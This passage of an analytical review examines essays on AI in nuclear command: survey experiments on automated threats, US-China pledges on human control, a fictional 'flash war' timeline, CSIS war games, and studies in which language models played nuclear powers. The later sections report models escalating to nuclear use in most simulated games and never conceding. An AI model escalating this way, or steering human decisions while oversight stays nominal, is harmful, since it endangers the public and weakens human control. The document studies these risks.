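| Willingness to cross the line | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | No significant difference | Lower: support fell by about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

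The second study was a harder test because it used milder wording. In the first, respondents had read that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence, and the matching one about Putin's control, because a real system might include an override. The effect on willingness to cross the line was then no longer statistically significant. They used the milder wording again for the MPs.

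Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence for automation "somewhat inconsistent", and the MPs' answers are the oddest part. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at just under 40% under both explicit threats, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. The researchers suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst case, or that they may have thought it easier to justify backing down from a machine. Johnson had anticipated something like the second explanation. He argued that if a danger comes from outside the two governments, it is less a test of their will, and stepping back does less damage to their reputations.

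Much of a threat's effect came from stating it plainly. In the first study, 35% of respondents thought Russian nuclear use likely after the vague warning and 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. A leader could therefore gain much credibility without giving a machine control. Explicit threats also had a drawback for the country making them, because they made the public more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons.

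These results count against a literal reading of Johnson's claim that the risks "preclude any likely bargaining benefits", since some benefit seems possible. But if he means that the risks outweigh the benefits, the surveys cannot refute him, because they measured how people reacted to a threat, not how often an automated launcher would misfire.

The chicken game shows how small the acceptable risk might be. Suppose automation made an opponent 9 percentage points more likely to yield, a figure loosely based on the MPs' answers. Turning a loss into a win is worth 2 points in the game, so the expected gain would be 0.18 points. Disaster scores −100, so an extra disaster risk of about 0.18%, or roughly 1 in 550, would cancel that gain. Different payoffs would change the figure, but a survey cannot show whether a real machine would add less risk than that.

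Fear of accidents may not help the threatener either. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest this fear could encourage the target to back down. That works if backing down gets the machine switched off, but the target gains less by complying if the machine might fire anyway. Pauly and McDermott discuss a similar problem with leaders who pretend to be mad, because an opponent has little reason to give in to someone who may attack regardless.

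The scenario also favoured the threatener because respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, whereas in a real crisis the target might suspect a bluff. Only Russia had automated its threat in the scenario. In the game of chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel wins only if the other driver can still swerve. If both sides automated incompatible threats, neither could back down. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation, and warn that its apparent advantages may tempt governments to adopt it.

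### Which states have promised to keep humans in control?

In 2023 Johnson wrote that nuclear-armed powers agreed, for now, that the danger of an accidental nuclear exchange outweighed any benefit of automating retaliation. Public commitments cover only some of these powers. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as having committed to limit AI and automation in nuclear command. Their list does not include Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

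The clearest agreement between rivals came after the essay, in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included this in its written account of their meeting. The statement covered only the launch decision, so it did not keep AI out of early warning or the systems that advise leaders, where many of the risks Johnson describes arise.

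Later talks produced broader but vaguer promises. After Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. None of the items was about nuclear launch.

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons specifically. Xi publicly called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global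 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but that is a more general aim.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The wording matters because a human can be "involved" without having much control. Perimetr would pass Bessent's test, since an officer in a bunker made the last decision. So would a system that gave an officer two minutes to approve a recommendation from a machine he or she had learned to trust.

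## How do the essays turn academic work into advice for policymakers?

Johnson reaches policymakers mainly through stories about fictional crises. In July 2022 he published an academic journal article with rules for writing such stories. Four days later, War on the Rocks published one of his own, about a nuclear war over Taiwan. The story breaks some of the rules, and the advice that follows it is short and general.

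### Rules for imagining a nuclear war

No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so researchers have no cases from which to calculate how one might start. *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (Johnson, 2022) contrasts world politics with chess, sport and the stock market, which are easier to model. How leaders behave in a crisis depends on a different combination of factors each time, including their alliances, politics at home and memories of earlier crises.

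Johnson proposes to fill the gap with "future counterfactuals". An ordinary counterfactual changes something in the past. For example, would the First World War have happened if nobody had assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand? In a future counterfactual, an idea Johnson takes from the political scientist Steven Weber, an analyst invents a future event and works out what could follow. The method is meant to challenge the "official future", the assumptions on which a bureaucracy bases its plans. Johnson's example is the collapse of the Soviet Union, which surprised most experts despite signs of decline.

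Known facts limit stories about the past, but a writer can make anything happen in a story about the future. To address this, Johnson proposes a set of tests adapted from the scholars Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin. The writer should specify a cause and explain how it leads to the outcome, without assuming that everything else would stay the same. The story should fit known facts and an established theory, and its technology should already exist or be close to arriving. It should also be clear what evidence would count against the story. The chain of causes should be short, because each extra link is another point where events could turn out differently.

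Johnson attaches no probabilities to his scenarios. He thinks any estimate would be crude because so many causes interact in a crisis, and he notes that people judge statistics poorly. He would rather measure a scenario by whether it changes how policymakers think and act than by whether it comes true.

One of the article's three US-China scenarios begins during a conflict in the South China Sea. A third party, perhaps a terrorist group, launches a cyber attack on both countries' early-warning satellites, and each government blames the other. The United States raises its nuclear alert level. It also sends malware into China's conventional command network to show resolve, but accidentally disables part of its nuclear command network. Beijing fears that it is about to lose control of its weapons, so it delegates "pre-launch authority" to AI decision-support systems and then launches a limited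 nuclear strike on US bases in Guam.

Johnson's academic work also drew on his writing for War on the Rocks. He cites his 2020 essay with Krabill when he introduces these scenarios.

Johnson claims the scenarios support the hypothesis that nuclear rivals with disruptive new technology are more likely to use force in ways that could lead to nuclear war. He reasons that each chain of events would be unlikely, or even impossible, without the technology. This is circular, because he wrote the technology into the plot, and removing it was bound to break the plot. A scenario can help planners find a route to war they had overlooked, but it cannot show that technology makes war more likely overall, because the same technology might calm other crises.

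### The 2025 "flash war"

The War on the Rocks story is set in 2025, during a long period of tension over Taiwan. The United States rushes out a prototype AI called the Strategic Prediction & Recommendation System (SPRS) before testing is complete. China responds with a similar adviser, the Strategic & Intelligence Advisory System (SIAS). Johnson then gives a timeline for the morning of the war.

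| Time | Event or machine advice | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with a Chinese unmanned vessel on an intelligence mission and sinks it | None described |
| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations push the crisis beyond what Beijing can contain | None described |
| 07:15 | Cyber intrusions hit US and Taiwanese military systems, and Chinese nuclear missile launchers start moving | None described |
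| 07:20 | SPRS recommends a stronger deterrence posture and a powerful show of force | At 07:25 the White House authorises an autonomous bomber flight over the Taiwan Strait |
| 07:35 | SIAS reports heavier communications between the US Pacific command and the Pentagon | None described |
| 07:40 | SIAS raises its assessment of the threat of a pre-emptive US strike | None described |
| 07:45 | SIAS advises a limited conventional strike on US forces in the Pacific, including the air base on Guam | At 07:50 Chinese military leaders authorise it |
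| 07:55 | SPRS warns of the attack and recommends an immediate limited nuclear strike | None in the timeline |

The two sides then fire nuclear weapons at each other, killing millions of people, and agree to stop. Afterwards nobody can fully explain why the machines gave the advice they did, partly because neither side kept adequate records.

The collision and the nuclear recommendation are only 85 minutes apart. The timeline twice shows leaders approving a machine's advice, and each time they take five minutes. Investigators are nevertheless relieved that neither side used fully autonomous weapons. The story's most useful idea is that governments could keep a promise of human control and still let machines determine how a crisis unfolds.

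The story meets some of the article's criteria. It has a clear trigger, it unfolds within a morning, and its technology is a modest extension of what existed in 2022. It also fits a familiar theory, in which each side mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

It does worse on consistency. According to the opening, leaders authorised the nuclear exchange on 12 December 2025, but the timeline is dated 14 June. Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, wins a third term in 2024, although the constitution allowed her only two. These mistakes are easy to fix, since the plot would work on either date and with a different president.

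A more serious problem is that the United States fields SPRS to support "non-lethal activities" such as logistics and energy management, yet the system ends up recommending a nuclear strike. Johnson says the great powers increasingly used AI to inform strategic decisions, so officials may have gradually given SPRS a bigger role. But the story never shows anyone doing so, or connecting SPRS to nuclear war plans.

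Johnson also leaves out the decision that most needs explaining, the one that turns a regional war into a nuclear one. According to the opening lines, political leaders authorised the exchange, but the timeline stops at the machine's recommendation. He doesn't explain why a US president facing a conventional attack would choose nuclear weapons over a conventional reply.

### Does a vivid story mislead?

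Details make a story easier to believe, but each one that has to be true makes the whole story less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a war needs eight steps after the collision, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. A reader who finds every step plausible may easily put it much higher.

Johnson wants to use this effect. In the journal article, he writes that people judge an event more probable when someone describes it in vivid, narrow terms, and that a well-designed scenario can turn this tendency "to good effect". He believes that officials underestimate the risk of accidental nuclear war, partly because of the illusion of control, so a scenario that raises their estimate could make it more accurate.

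Nobody knows how much the story should change a reader's view. Without even a rough probability for the events it describes, a reader cannot tell whether it has corrected a bias or replaced it with another. Planners have to choose between many possible dangers, and the most memorable one may not deserve the most money.

The journal article lists its assumptions, such as an existing crisis between two nuclear powers, and includes the caveat that each scenario on its own may look improbable or preventable. The essay calls its story a "fictional counterfactual" but leaves out nearly all of this. The omissions make it easier to read, but they leave a busy official with a dramatic story and few warnings about its limits.

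### Experienced officials in a crisis game

*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers some evidence on how people might behave in such a crisis. It describes two war games from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. The paper criticizes earlier scenarios and literature reviews for warning of "flash wars" without testing the idea.

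The players led Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. They did not know that the organisers had scripted Purple State to escalate whatever the players did. In the first round they chose three responses from a menu of 24, including diplomatic and economic ones. Purple State then attacked the ally's bases, killing four Green State advisers. In the third round it launched much larger conventional strikes, hitting Green State's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

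The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One received intelligence about how far Purple State had built AI into its military and government, while the other knew only that Purple State had AI. The groups showed no statistically significant difference in overall strategy or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. Both looked for ways to slow the crisis down, often through diplomacy.

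Not knowing about the rival's AI did seem to matter once fighting had spread. In the third round, the group without this information chose significantly more aggressive conventional responses. Some players also worried that an attack on Purple State's communications would leave its AI giving worse advice based on old data.

These results give some reason to doubt that officials would simply follow events as they do in the flash war, but the evidence is weak because no machine advised the players. Both groups also faced a rival with AI, so the game could not test whether AI itself made the crisis more dangerous. With only 29 players, a real difference between the groups could easily have gone undetected. CSIS acknowledges the small sample and says that future games should include more players from outside the United States.

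### Language models in charge of nuclear weapons

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, had AI language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. He used three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

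On every turn, the models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, though in two of them a simulated accident had turned a lesser choice into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely deterred opponents, who de-escalated afterwards only 25% of the time.

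Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. This fits Johnson's concern about shrinking decision time, but the deadline games also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the 95% figure as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes, but Payne's paper describes it as actual nuclear use. Payne counted every kind of action that scored 450 or more on his escalation scale, and two of those kinds are threats. The figure could therefore include games in which neither side fired a nuclear weapon.

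The rules also rewarded aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Accidents could only make an action more severe. No humans played under the same rules, so it is unclear how much of the models' behaviour was due to the game.

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation. They varied the country and wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

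Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the setting probably matters a great deal. A model that answers one multiple-choice question has no opponent and nothing to win. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 had many turns to escalate, and a losing position could make an extreme move attractive. A real AI adviser's situation would fall between the two, because the crisis would continue but a human would make the final choice.

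Jensen and colleagues also found that models gave inconsistent advice, a problem that Johnson's story leaves out. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president who consulted SPRS once would not know whether asking again would have produced different advice. However, the benchmark had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with one another too.

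Neither study shows that a model's advice could persuade a government to start a nuclear war. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody was giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos". He was more concerned about AI that advises human strategists, which is also the danger in the flash war. A direct test would put experienced officials under time pressure and give some of them an AI adviser, but neither CSIS nor Payne ran such a test.

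### What should governments do?

Johnson and Krabill ended the 2020 essay with questions. In 2022 Johnson offered three principles for nuclear weapon systems: avoid unnecessary complexity, protect them against traditional and digital threats, and keep them separate from conventional forces where possible. He says the last principle would probably rule out the dual-use systems in his story.

Separating nuclear from conventional systems would be expensive and sometimes militarily undesirable, which Johnson does not discuss. The US early-warning satellites that Acton describes also help to intercept conventional missiles, so Washington would have to pay for a second set or accept weaker missile defences. China would have to replace the DF-26, which can carry out both nuclear and conventional missions, with separate missiles for each. Rivals would also need a way to verify the separation, since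 a promise alone would do little to reassure them.

The principles don't address the main failures in the flash war, either. Both governments deployed their advisers before they had finished testing them. SPRS gave advice far outside its original purpose, leaders acted within minutes, and nobody kept proper records. The story is therefore a better argument for full testing, strict limits on what each system may advise, and a minimum time for human review, none of which Johnson recommends in the essay.

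The 2023 essay offers even less policy advice. Johnson recommends imaginative scenarios, computer modelling and tabletop war games to expose mistaken assumptions. This is advice about how to study the problem, and it leaves defence ministers to decide what to buy, ban or negotiate.

Johnson went a little further in his October 2023 talk for the US military's Strategic Multilayer Assessment programme. NSI's summary lists four areas for action: safer nuclear weapons, better command and control protocols, safeguards to limit the consequences of errors, and arms control combined with norms and dialogue. The last requires more than one government, but the summary gives no terms for an agreement. CSIS is somewhat more specific. It proposes rules on attacks against the networks that process information and support decisions in rival nuclear states, and wants US and Chinese officials to discuss automation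 before a crisis over Taiwan.

### Have policymakers listened?

The reading list for Johnson's 2023 talk included two of the essays. This is evidence that the essays reached readers, but not that anyone changed a plan or a weapon because of them. By Johnson's standard, a scenario succeeds only if it changes how people think and eventually what they do.

Payne cites Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* for the argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals that deterrence depends on. But he also includes the book among works that had to theorise about how AI would reason in a crisis because they lacked data on the decisions AI systems actually make.
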